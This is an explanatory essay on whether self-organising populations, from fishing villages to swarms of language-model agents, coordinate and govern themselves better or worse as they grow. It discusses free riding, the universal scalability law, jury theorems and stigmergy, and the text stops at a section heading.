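# How the Quality of Governance and Coordination Changes with the Size of Self-Organising Agent Populations

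## What governance, coordination and population size mean here

A self-organising population is a group whose members settle among themselves who does what, which conventions to follow and how to treat those who break them. Examples include fishing villages, volunteer projects such as Wikipedia and some teams of AI programs. Economists, political scientists, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether such groups govern and coordinate themselves better or worse as they grow. AI developers now face the question directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 AI agents that build software in one shared code repository. A developer who sees forty agents share a repository well still has to ask whether four thousand would do the same.

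An answer to how governance and coordination change with population size has to state what counts as an agent, what counts as sharing well, and what else grows with the population. Counting the pairs of agents is not enough. Forty agents form 780 pairs, and four thousand form about eight million, so if every agent had to settle matters with every other, the larger group would have time for little else. Real groups seldom work like that, because they split into teams, appoint go-betweens or follow a posted rule. Four thousand members may also have skills that forty lack.

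### Agents and populations

An agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, roughly as *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) defines it. People and firms are both agents in this sense. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, decides what to do next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, while *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies it to any component that turns a prompt into a response.

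Population size, written N, is the number of agents that can affect one another's outcomes. A thousand programs working on unconnected problems are a thousand separate populations, each with N = 1. N can be larger than n, the number of agents in one interacting group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users (N = 512) whose AI assistants played games in groups of n = 4 or n = 64. A language model wrote each assistant's strategy beforehand as a short piece of code, and that code, rather than the model, chose the moves.

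The number of agents present can also overstate how many contribute. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), about 45 percent of 256 agents run together chose to stay idle, leaving roughly 140 at work. Ten copies of one model that all make the same mistake also supply less evidence than ten independent judges. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore estimates an effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the actual team.

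### Self-organisation, governance and institutions

A population is self-organising to the extent that its roles, rules or shared choices arise from interaction among the agents rather than being assigned from outside. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) traces the modern term to W. Ross Ashby, who used it in 1947 for systems in which local interactions produce a global pattern without a central authority. Populations of language-model agents are nearly always only partly self-organising, because people write the prompts and build the channel through which the agents talk. In Dochkina's most successful arrangement, for example, the experimenter fixed the order in which agents worked, and each agent then chose its own role or sat out.

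Governance is the making, applying and changing of rules that bind the members of a population. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguished three levels of rules, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies to AI agents. In a fishery, a catch limit is a rule of day-to-day action. The procedure by which the fishers vote to change that limit is a collective-choice rule. A constitutional rule settles who may vote and how the voting procedure can change. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, in which five language-model agents share a simulated lake, propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them by majority and are then bound by the laws that pass.

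An institution is a lasting rule or role that shapes what members do, such as a vote, a sanction, a reputation record or an elected leader. The best-known definition, from the economist Douglass North's *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), includes formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce both. It distinguishes institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations, the players. North had institutions devised by humans in mind, but rules, norms and enforcement can also exist among programs.

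### Agreeing, agreeing well and keeping to a rule

The word "coordination" covers three achievements that a population can have separately.

One kind of coordination is simple agreement. Hammond and colleagues use the example of drivers, who can all keep left or all keep right, to show that two good conventions can be incompatible. Once everyone keeps left, no driver gains by switching sides, so the convention holds without police.

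Agreeing on something good is harder than just agreeing. Forty programmers may all adopt the same slow tool, and each would be worse off switching alone. A consensus may also differ from what the members wanted at the start. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) rewarded pairs of simulated agents for choosing the same word, and some populations settled on the word that their members had at first disfavoured. Both words earned the same reward, so nobody lost points as a result. Hammond and colleagues use the term "miscoordination" for cases where agents share a goal but fail to reach it together.

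It is harder still to keep to a rule when members gain by breaking it, because their interests conflict. A fisher who has agreed to a quota still gains from using one more net. This is a social dilemma, in which each member gains by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute. Talk is enough to solve the driving problem, since one driver can announce a side and nobody has a reason to lie about it or deviate. In the fishery, a promise to hold back does not reduce the gain from breaking it.

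### Three social dilemmas

Much of the evidence on group size comes from three simple games. Willis and colleagues describe all three in the same form, with groups of 4 to 256 players and 20 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects, and learns only how many cooperated in the previous round. The numbers below use their rules with 40 players.

In the **public goods game**, each player has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor k and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. If c players contribute, everyone receives k × c/n, and those who kept their unit still have it. With k = 2, each player ends with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. But a contributor gets back only k/n from their own unit, which is called the marginal return. With k = 2 and n = 40, it is 2/40,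 or 0.05. As long as the marginal return is below 1, a player who cares only about their payoff keeps the unit.

In the **collective-risk game**, players avert a disaster if they reach a threshold of at least half of them contributing their unit. Everyone then receives 2; otherwise, players have only the units they kept. The best total for 40 players is 100, when exactly 20 contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. The worst is 21, when 19 contribute, compared with 40 when nobody does. In a well-known version for human players, six people start with 40 euros each and have ten rounds to bring a common account to 120 euros. If they fall short, they have a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have kept.

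In the **common-pool resource** game, players harvest from a stock that regrows. Willis and colleagues start the stock at 4 units per player, or 160 for a group of 40. When the stock is full, a restrained player takes 2 units and an intensive harvester takes 4. If all 40 players show restraint, 80 units remain and grow back to 160. If only half do, 40 remain and grow back to 100, leaving less for the next round. If nobody does, the stock falls to zero and never recovers.

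### Measuring coordination quality

Coordination quality is how a population's joint result compares, on a stated measure, with the best and worst results it could have achieved. Four such measures are used repeatedly.

The *level of agreement* is the share of agents that make the most common choice. If 36 of 40 agents use the same name for an object, the level of agreement is 0.9.

The *share of attainable welfare* measures how far the group's total payoff is from the lowest possible total, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest to the highest. Suppose 30 of the 40 players contribute in the public goods game. The total payoff is 70, the lowest possible is 40 and the highest is 80, so the share is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75.

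*Task success* is the fraction of jobs done properly, or a grade for the work. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged, so 30 merged out of 40 opened would score 0.75. Dochkina had a separate language model grade each solution from 1 to 4 on four criteria and divided the sum by 16. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.25, which affects comparisons with scales that start at zero.

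*Cost per unit of result* is the resources a group used divided by what it achieved. Anthropic's swarm of 45 agents used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to find 266 software vulnerabilities, or about 100,000 tokens each. Agents working independently used about 310,000 per vulnerability, but the two methods were comparable when Anthropic counted only the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search. Part of any group's cost is coordination cost, the time, messages or computation used to fit agents' actions together rather than to do the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent first rises with population, until coordination costs bring diminishing returns.

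A claim that coordination "improves with size" means little without a stated measure, because one population can score at the top of one measure and at the bottom of another. If forty players all keep their unit in the public goods game, they agree perfectly but reach none of the attainable welfare. Anthropic saw something close to this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents all settled on one strategy and all defected at once. In its software experiment, swarms of newer models merged most of the changes they proposed but still built bad games. Equal scores on a single measure can also hide different outcomes. Rehm counted a community as surviving if it lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. Under severe scarcity, communities survived in 27.5 percent of runs with longer reasoning and in the same share with a starting treasury. Every community that survived with longer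 reasoning had removed members, while almost all of those that survived with the treasury kept everyone.

### Scaling laws and scaling rules

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a measured quantity from population size over a stated range. The usual form is Y = aN^b, where Y is the quantity, N is the population size, a sets the general level of Y, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast Y changes with N. Doubling N multiplies Y by 2^b, whatever the starting size. The constant a cancels out of such comparisons, so b alone determines the proportional change in Y when a population grows from 10 agents to 1,000.

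| Exponent b | Y when N doubles | Y when N rises from 10 to 1,000 | Y per agent over the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 100 | unchanged |
| 1.15 | × 2.22 | × about 200 | × about 2 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 10,000 | × 100 |

Small differences in b add up over a wide range of population sizes. An exponent of 1.15 is close to 1 but gives twice the result at a thousand agents. Exponents can also differ within one system. In the method that *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) examines, prompt length grows in proportion to N, while the table of how each agent relates to every other agent grows as N².

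The last column of the table shows why total and per-agent quantities need separate names. Dividing a total by N lowers its exponent by one. At b = 0.5, when N grows a hundredfold, a population's output rises tenfold while output per member falls to a tenth, so reporting only one of these figures can make the same data look like success or failure. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) reports a nearly constant cost per agent from 8 to 32 agents, so the total cost roughly quadrupled. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies how long agents take to agree on an arbitrary label. This time grows in proportion to N when counted in rounds per agent, and as N² when counted in single exchanges across the whole population. Agreement and welfare shares cannot exceed 1, so a rising power law can describe them only over a limited range of N.

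Every scaling law also depends on a scaling rule, the choice of what to hold fixed, per agent or in total, while N changes. Willis and colleagues kept k at 2 in the public goods game for every group size. The marginal return then falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to less than 0.01 in a group of 256, so the larger group also faces a much stronger temptation not to contribute. An experimenter could instead hold the marginal return at 0.5 by raising k to 128, but universal contribution would then yield 128 times as much as universal refusal, compared with twice as much in the group of 4. The scaling rule also covers communication. *Waggle* (2026) keeps each agent's communication bounded as the population grows to 128, which is a different test from one in which every agent reads every message. Two experimenters with identical agents could find opposite effects of size because they chose different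 scaling rules.

### Five answers

Researchers have given four main answers to the question about forty agents and four thousand, and sceptics add a fifth.

- Coordination worsens as populations grow, because free riding becomes more tempting and the cost of fitting actions together outruns the gain from extra members.
- Larger populations coordinate as well or better, because they can divide labour, draw on more knowledge and average out individual errors.
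- Outcomes change abruptly at a critical size, where the kind of collective result changes and not only its degree, so that forty agents may be a poor guide to four thousand.
- Institutions matter more than numbers, so a large population with working rules will do better than a small one without them.
- No general law exists, the sceptics hold, because the effect of size depends on the task, the measure and the scaling rule, and studies that report opposite results for the same N often have, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out, no shared axis on which to compare them.

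## The case that coordination worsens as populations grow

The pessimistic view is that as a group grows, coordination takes more effort and members are more tempted to free-ride on others. These are separate problems, since the effort of coordinating would hamper even a perfectly loyal team, and the temptation to free-ride would hamper a group even if communication took no effort.

### More pairs to keep in step

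N agents can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Frederick Brooks based a well-known warning against large teams on this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He objected that measuring jobs in man-months treats people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable in jobs such as reaping wheat or picking cotton, where workers don't need to communicate. In programming, each worker needs training, and the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If each part of the task must also be coordinated separately with every other part, the coordination effort grows with the number of pairs.

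Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of work and each pair of workers must meet for half an hour, which uses one working hour between them. Ten workers have 45 meetings and finish in 104.5 hours. Forty-five workers have 990 meetings and finish in about 44 hours. With a thousand workers, each does one hour of the job but spends almost 500 hours in meetings, so they take about 500 hours, longer than either smaller group.

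Brooks's law, the slogan that adding people to a late software project makes it later, rests mostly on a different problem, the disruption of adding people partway through a job. In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job of twelve man-months and reach the first monthly milestone a month late. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, so three man-months go to unplanned work. At the end of the third month, more than seven man-months of work remain, with five trained people and one month to do it. The project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. The example is weaker evidence about how a team of five compares with a team of three if both start complete.

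Growth in the number of pairs is a problem only when everyone must deal with everyone else. If each worker in the 1,000-hour job meets just five others, meetings take 2.5 hours per person at any team size, and extra workers always shorten the job. The result also depends on the job staying the same size as the team grows. If each of the thousand workers instead brings another 1,000 hours of work, each still spends about 500 hours in meetings, but this is only a third of their time. Together they produce about 667 times as much as one worker alone, which is wasteful but far from a collapse.

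### The universal scalability law

Some delays come from queueing rather than from meetings. If a shared code repository accepts one change at a time, agents wait for it however little they have to say to each other. Neil Gunther, an analyst of computer performance, combined waiting and pairwise costs in the universal scalability law, which describes how a computer system's output changes as it gains processors or users:

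X(N) = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here X(N) is the output of N agents as a multiple of one agent's output. The parameter s is the share of the work that agents must do one at a time because they need the same resource. The parameter κ (kappa) is the extra work needed to keep each pair of agents consistent, and is unrelated to the multiplier k in the public goods game.

The law is easier to read as the time that N agents take over a fixed job, relative to one agent. That time is 1/X(N), which rearranges to

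(1 − s)/N + s + κ(N − 1).

The first term shrinks as more agents share the work, the second stays constant, and the third grows with each added agent. Total time is lowest where the slope is zero, which means −(1 − s)/N² + κ = 0, so the best population size is N = √((1 − s)/κ).

If s = 0.05 and κ = 0.0005, the value for meetings in the 1,000-hour job above, the peak is at √(0.95/0.0005), or about 44 agents.

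| Agents | Output with waiting only (s = 0.05) | Output with pairwise costs only (κ = 0.0005) | Output with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With waiting alone, output rises with group size towards a ceiling of 1/s, here the work of 20 agents. Pairwise costs make output fall as the group grows further, and with both in play a thousand agents do the work of fewer than two. At ten agents, however, the pairwise cost lowers output by only 3 percent, so someone who measured teams of ten could easily miss the cost that determines output at a thousand.

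The law assumes that s and κ stay the same as the population grows, but a group can change κ by splitting into teams or finding a more efficient way to keep its members consistent. Cutting κ to a hundredth of its value moves the peak from 44 agents to about 436, where output is 18.4, close to the ceiling. Measurements are needed to establish whether real teams have a peak, and where. The formula also covers only the amount of work done, not whether the group has settled on a good or bad convention.

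### Limits on attention

As a group grows, its members may also run out of attention before they run out of time. In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, the archaeologist Gregory Johnson (1982) called the strain that communication puts on a growing group "scalar stress". Johnson drew first on laboratory studies of groups of up to about 20 people solving problems together. In groups of fewer than six, decisions improved with size. In leaderless groups of more than six, members agreed less and were less satisfied with how the group performed. Leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. Johnson suggested that a person can follow only so many exchanges at once, and cited psychological research showing that people can hold around seven items in immediate memory.

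Johnson also used data on the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, as a test outside the laboratory. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks. A population 2.5 times as large therefore had roughly 7.6 times as many disputes. If disputes rose in proportion to headcount, the ratio would be 2.5. If they rose with the number of pairs of individuals, it would be 6.3, and with the number of pairs of extended families, 7.4. Johnson concluded that the units under strain were families rather than individuals.

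The data support only part of that conclusion. Disputes did grow much faster than headcount between these camps, but comparing two camp sizes cannot show which unit matters or rule out some other difference between the camps. Anything that grows roughly as the square of population would increase by a factor of about 2.5², or 6.25, and the uncertainty in the dispute counts alone puts the observed ratio anywhere from 6.5 to 8.7.

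Johnson turned to families to explain how egalitarian camps of forty could exist if six is a limit. He proposed that people agree first within each family and the families then agree with one another, so a large !Kung camp needs a consensus among only three or four parties. He found a similar pattern in figures for twelve peoples of highland New Guinea, whose largest political units ranged from about 180 to 2,400 people but contained on average only 4.2 clans. Johnson called this a "sequential hierarchy" and admitted he did not know how it worked. If he is right, scalar stress limits the number of parties to a decision, and headcount is a poor guide to when a group will reach that limit.

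A more famous limit is Dunbar's number, the claim that a person can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar fitted a line across primate species relating social group size to the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Extending the line to humans gave a group size of about 148. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the analysis in *"Dunbar's number" deconstructed* (2021), with newer data and several statistical methods. One family of methods gave average estimates of 69 to 109 and another gave 16 to 42. The 95 percent confidence intervals ran from 4 to 520 and from 2 to 336 respectively, so the primate data are compatible with almost any human group size that anyone has proposed.

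This criticism discredits the specific number but not the general idea that people can maintain only so many relationships, since nobody can keep up with a million acquaintances. But that limit constrains a population only if its members must know one another. Drivers can all keep to the left without knowing each other, and a public record of who has paid means nobody has to remember. The neocortex regression also can't be used to estimate how many partners a computer program can track.

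### A shrinking share of the benefit

The problems described so far would affect even agents who want the same thing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers them a separate reward, even when they agree completely on what they want and how to get it. Economists and political scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it.

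His argument concerns collective goods, which nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10,000 and would save a town's property owners $100,000 in tax. With five equal owners, each would save $20,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With fifty, each would save $2,000, and none will pay for it alone. In general, a member will provide the good alone if their share of the group's total gain is larger than the cost divided by that total, which is one tenth in this example.

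Even a group that gets some of the good will usually get too little. The group should keep buying until another dollar brings in only a dollar of benefit. An individual stops when another dollar brings them only a dollar, and for one of fifty equal owners that happens while each extra dollar is still worth fifty dollars to the town. Inequality helps, because an owner who holds a fifth of the property will pay for the campaign and the rest will benefit for free. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small.

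The same logic holds in the public goods game, where the marginal return is k/n. If m of the other n − 1 players contribute, a player who keeps their unit ends with 1 + km/n, and a player who contributes it ends with k(m + 1)/n. Contributing therefore leaves a player 1 − k/n worse off, whatever m is.

With k = 2, that loss is 0.5 in a group of 4, 0.95 in a group of 40 and 0.9995 in a group of 4,000. The temptation to free-ride grows with group size, but nearly all of the growth happens while groups are still small. On this mechanism alone, a developer who has seen forty agents contribute consistently has little reason to expect four thousand to free-ride.

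Olson also expected trouble in large groups because their members don't notice when one person stops contributing. In a medium-sized group, members notice and may react. What he called a latent group is so large that a single contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone, so nobody reacts when a member stops contributing, and nobody has a reason to contribute. Whether members can notice depends on information as well as group size. Olson granted that a group can publicise who has contributed, but he doubted that groups had done much else to make individual efforts noticeable.

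The shrinking return depends on the group dividing a benefit among its members, and some benefits are not divided. A programmer who spends an hour fixing a fault that wastes two hours of every user's time gains an hour whether there are four users or four million. Olson allowed for such cases in a footnote but thought them trivial in practice. He added that the supply would still fall further short of the ideal as the group grew, because each new user makes more fixing worthwhile for the group but gives the programmer no reason to do more. This complaint is weaker than the original one, because the larger group wastes more of its potential but leaves no member worse off than before.

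The effect of group size also depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that compete for a prize by lobbying. In their model, larger groups are more effective, even if members must divide the prize, when the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as its square. If each person's cost is the square of their effort, ten people who each put in ten units bear a total cost of 1,000, while a hundred people who each put in one unit produce the same total effort at a cost of 100. Each member of the larger group has a tenth as much to gain but needs to do only a tenth as much, at a hundredth of the cost. When costs rise more gently, larger groups can still be more effective if the prize is partly public, contrary to Olson's conclusion.

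### Reciprocity in large groups

Olson's free riders do not expect their free riding to change how others treat them later. If the same people meet repeatedly, they can cooperate on condition that others do. This works well between two people, because a player who answers each move in kind punishes only the defector. In a group sharing one public good, a player cannot withhold cooperation from a defector without withholding it from everyone.

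Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988) that reciprocity is likely to evolve only when groups are quite small. If reciprocators insist on full cooperation, a single defector ends it, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. When 90 percent of a population are reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator's partners are all reciprocators 90 percent of the time in a pair, 39 percent of the time in a group of ten, and less than 2 percent of the time in a group of forty. Reciprocators who tolerate some defection can keep cooperating in larger groups, but defectors can then benefit without contributing.

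Reciprocity is even harder to get started. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses by cooperating in the first round, so the strategy can spread only if reciprocators land in the same groups more often than chance would put them there. Relatedness, meaning similarity through common descent, has this effect. The 1988 model treated each groupmate as an independent draw with the same probability of being a fellow cooperator. *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019) calls that approach inadequate because relatives cluster, so if one groupmate shares a trait by descent, others probably do too.

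Accounting for clustering makes a large difference, especially in larger groups. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, derived the odds for bands drawn from a larger population with limited migration. At a relatedness of 0.05, a rare cooperator can expect 5 percent of its bandmates to be cooperators too. Suppose cooperation continues if a band of ten has at least three cooperators, or a band of forty has at least ten. Under independent draws, a rare cooperator is in such a band about 7 percent of the time when n = 10 and about 0.01 percent of the time when n = 40. With clustering, the figures are 9.5 percent and 2 percent, so the larger band's disadvantage falls from a factor of nearly 700 to about 5.

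Larger groups are still at a disadvantage in the model by Boyd and colleagues. In bands of ten, tolerant reciprocators could increase after a modest number of repeated interactions, provided relatedness was not too low. In bands of forty, they needed a very large number of interactions when relatedness was low. Strategies that demanded cooperation from most of the band were very unlikely to spread. Even with favourable assumptions about competition between groups, the model predicted cooperation only for small groups with relatedness at the high end of the available estimates.

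Part of the difficulty may come from modelling cooperation as all or nothing. Takezawa, in a talk on *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprcity in sizable groups'*, called the 1988 conclusion premature and reported that the results change significantly if players smoothly adjust their contributions to the average of what others give. Group size still matters with graded responses, however. In the simulations in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, the success of a family of strategies that includes a proportional form of tit-for-tat depended critically on group size.

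Reciprocity is more likely to sustain cooperation when members can direct it at particular people. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), people played a public goods game in groups averaging 39. After each round, every player also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours on a ring. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had given little to the public good, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. Players could therefore punish a low contributor without monitoring everyone else or punishing the whole group. The pessimistic result applies to groups whose members can respond only to the group as a whole.

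Where neither self-interest nor reciprocity is enough, Olson's remedy was a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on what each member does. But someone has to agree on the rule, watch the members and pay for enforcement, so preventing free riding also requires costly coordination. Olson counted this cost among the reasons large groups fail, because a larger group must spend more on organising before it obtains anything. He also conceded that the cost per member need not rise, because organisation has economies of scale. One inspector's salary, split among four thousand members, costs each of them a hundredth of what it would cost each of forty, provided that one inspector can watch them all.

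## The case that larger populations coordinate as well or better

Those who think larger groups coordinate as well or better accept that, as a group grows, the number of pairs rises and each member's share shrinks, but they argue that large groups don't have to rely on pairwise talk and equal shares. A large group can decide by vote, leave a shared expense to whoever most wants the result, split its work into narrow jobs, and keep a common record that members read instead of messaging each other.

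### Averaging out errors

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each of its n members (n is odd) is right with the same probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m),

where m runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m members out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

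Adding two members to a group of nine can change the majority verdict only if the nine were split five to four. In that case, the new members correct a wrong verdict if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong. If each member is independently right with probability p = 0.6, corrections are 1.5 times as common as new errors, so the larger group is right more often. If p is below one half, new errors are more common and each added pair makes the group less accurate. Members don't need to communicate, so the effort of voting and counting grows only in proportion to the group's size, n.

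Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires that one member being right tells us nothing about whether another is right. A secret ballot does not guarantee this. Jurors who never speak to each other may have heard the same lying witness, and copies of one language model have far more in common than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. Suppose the evidence is good on three quarters of questions, where each member is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30 percent of the time. Each member is right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority can never be right more than 75 percent of the time, however large the group.

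| Members | Independent, 60% right | Same average, shared evidence | Independent, 40% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 2% |

Growth still helps in the middle column, but about three quarters of the gain comes by the eleventh member.

### Enough willing contributors

In Condorcet's model, voters lose nothing by voting well. For cases where people must give something up to contribute, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) answer Olson in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They argue that he is right only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it, as when a university department needs one computer terminal for every two members.

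A bridge, by contrast, costs the same however many people cross it. Oliver and Marwell call this jointness of supply. Their example is the fee for connecting a computer centre to BITNET, an early academic network. Suppose one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 percent for 10 users, 63 percent for 100 and almost 100 percent for 1,000.

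This calculation assumes that the willing share stays at one in a hundred as the group grows. But people who would pay if nobody else would may wait for someone else in a centre of a thousand. If the willing share fell tenfold each time the centre grew tenfold, the chance of having at least one willing person would stay near 10 percent at every size. Oliver and Marwell concede that people leave things to others, but doubt that the effect is strong enough to cancel the gain from size. When a power cut affects more homes, a smaller proportion of residents may report it, but the electricity company usually gets more calls.

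Larger groups may need fewer contributors. Suppose a software package costs $125 and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give $5, covering the cost takes 25 people at any group size, but if a few would give much more than the rest, a larger group contains more of those few. For one such distribution, Oliver and Marwell calculate that covering the cost takes at least 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. Seven people form 21 pairs, compared with 105 for fifteen people, so the larger group may have less organising to do.

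The seven still have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell expect they often will, since rich people tend to know other rich people, and residents in the path of a planned expressway live near each other. A population of programs has no such ties unless someone supplies them. The effect also depends on members differing from one another. Ten thousand copies of one model with equal budgets are like the users who would each give exactly $5.

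### Narrower jobs and better matches

Members of a larger group can each specialise in a narrower task. *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes a workshop where ten people divided pin-making into separate operations and made about 48,000 pins a day, when an untrained person working alone might not have made twenty. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. A heart surgeon can find enough patients in a large city but not in a village, and this kind of specialisation is one explanation for why large cities produce more per person.

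A larger population is more likely to include an agent suited to an unusual task. If one agent in fifty can do the task, a group of 10 has an 18 percent chance of including such an agent, and a group of 200 has a 98 percent chance. To benefit, the group must also be able to identify that agent.

Copies of one language model have the same abilities, but they can be given different information. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that an agent that is given only the database file writes better database code than one that has to keep a whole codebase in context. Osmani adds that three specialised agents reliably outperform one generalist that has three times as long. Total working time is the same in both cases, so if this is true in general, using more agents improves results even without more total working time.

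The gain from specialisation stops when the separate jobs run out. If a project divides into twenty kinds of work, a twenty-first agent has nothing new to specialise in. This may be why nearly half of Dochkina's 256 agents were idle.

### Coordinating through a shared record

Specialists have to coordinate their work, and social insects do this without plans or meetings. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this mechanism "stigmergy" in 1959. Heylighen (2016) explains in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* that an agent's work leaves a trace in the environment, which stimulates further work by the same agent or another. Termites drop soil where soil has already piled up. Ants follow the stronger scent trails and strengthen them as they walk. A reader who notices a mistake on Wikipedia corrects it, and the next reader starts from the corrected page. In *Stigmergy*, a later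 essay for general readers, Heylighen argues that this mechanism scales where central control and explicit communication do not, because contributors interact with the medium rather than with each other.

In the 1,000-hour job described earlier, a thousand workers who all met in pairs needed about 500 hours to finish. If each worker instead spends five hours reading and updating a common record, ten workers finish in 105 hours and a thousand finish in six.

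Teams of language-model agents already work this way through shared documents, task queues and code repositories. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes one arrangement that a developer sets up with a single 1,400-word prompt. Some agents look for faults and post them on a shared board, others propose fixes, and reviewing agents decide which fixes to merge. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini at Anthropic, describes 16 agents that shared one codebase and wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. Sixteen agents can evidently coordinate a large project through the code itself. To judge whether they did better than a single agent, we would need to know what one agent could have built for the same $20,000.

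A shared record becomes congested when every agent has to follow all of it. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents wrote code in one document, watching each other's edits instead of sending messages. Each edit notified every agent, so the work of watching grew with the number of agents times the number of edits. If each agent makes ten edits an hour, five agents generate 250 notifications an hour and 500 agents generate 2.5 million. Notifications therefore grow with the square of the number of agents, as messages do when everyone messages everyone. The work per agent stays flat only if each agent reads a limited part of the record, like a Wikipedia editor who watches a few pages.

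*Waggle* limits each agent to the traces that its immediate neighbours pass on, and the traces expire. When 64 agents had to combine privately held information to complete a task, this method succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for simpler ways of exchanging information. Giving the simpler methods more rounds of interaction did not close the gap, so the agents needed a good rule for using traces as well as access to them.

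Congestion also arises when agents queue to write. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had agents claim tasks in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and even when locking worked, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. If waiting was the only thing slowing them down, this corresponds to s between 0.3 and 0.47 in the universal scalability law. Total output would then be limited to the work of between two and three and a half agents, and a thousand agents would have done hardly more than twenty did.

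Pugachev's document needed no lock because it merged simultaneous edits automatically and every copy ended up identical. But two edits can merge cleanly and still contradict each other, such as by defining the same thing twice. In a preliminary inspection, the rate of such conflicts was estimated at 5 to 10 percent. Parallel agents were 21.1 percent faster than agents working one after another on a noughts-and-crosses game, whose parts are largely separate, but 39.4 percent slower on an animation tool, whose parts share data. Coordination does not explain the whole slowdown, since the parallel agents also wrote nearly three times as much code for the animation tool.

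Old traces can also mislead. Ant trails evaporate, and according to the Self-Organization Wiki's *Stigmergy*, they must evaporate faster when information goes out of date sooner. A larger population changes the shared work more quickly, so its notes must either expire sooner or get more upkeep.

A shared record mainly reduces the effort of coordinating, not the incentive to cheat. Termites in one colony have little such incentive, but a fisher who has read the catch log still gains from using an extra net. The log helps against free riding only if other fishers use it to respond to those who take too much.

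### The claim that more agents help

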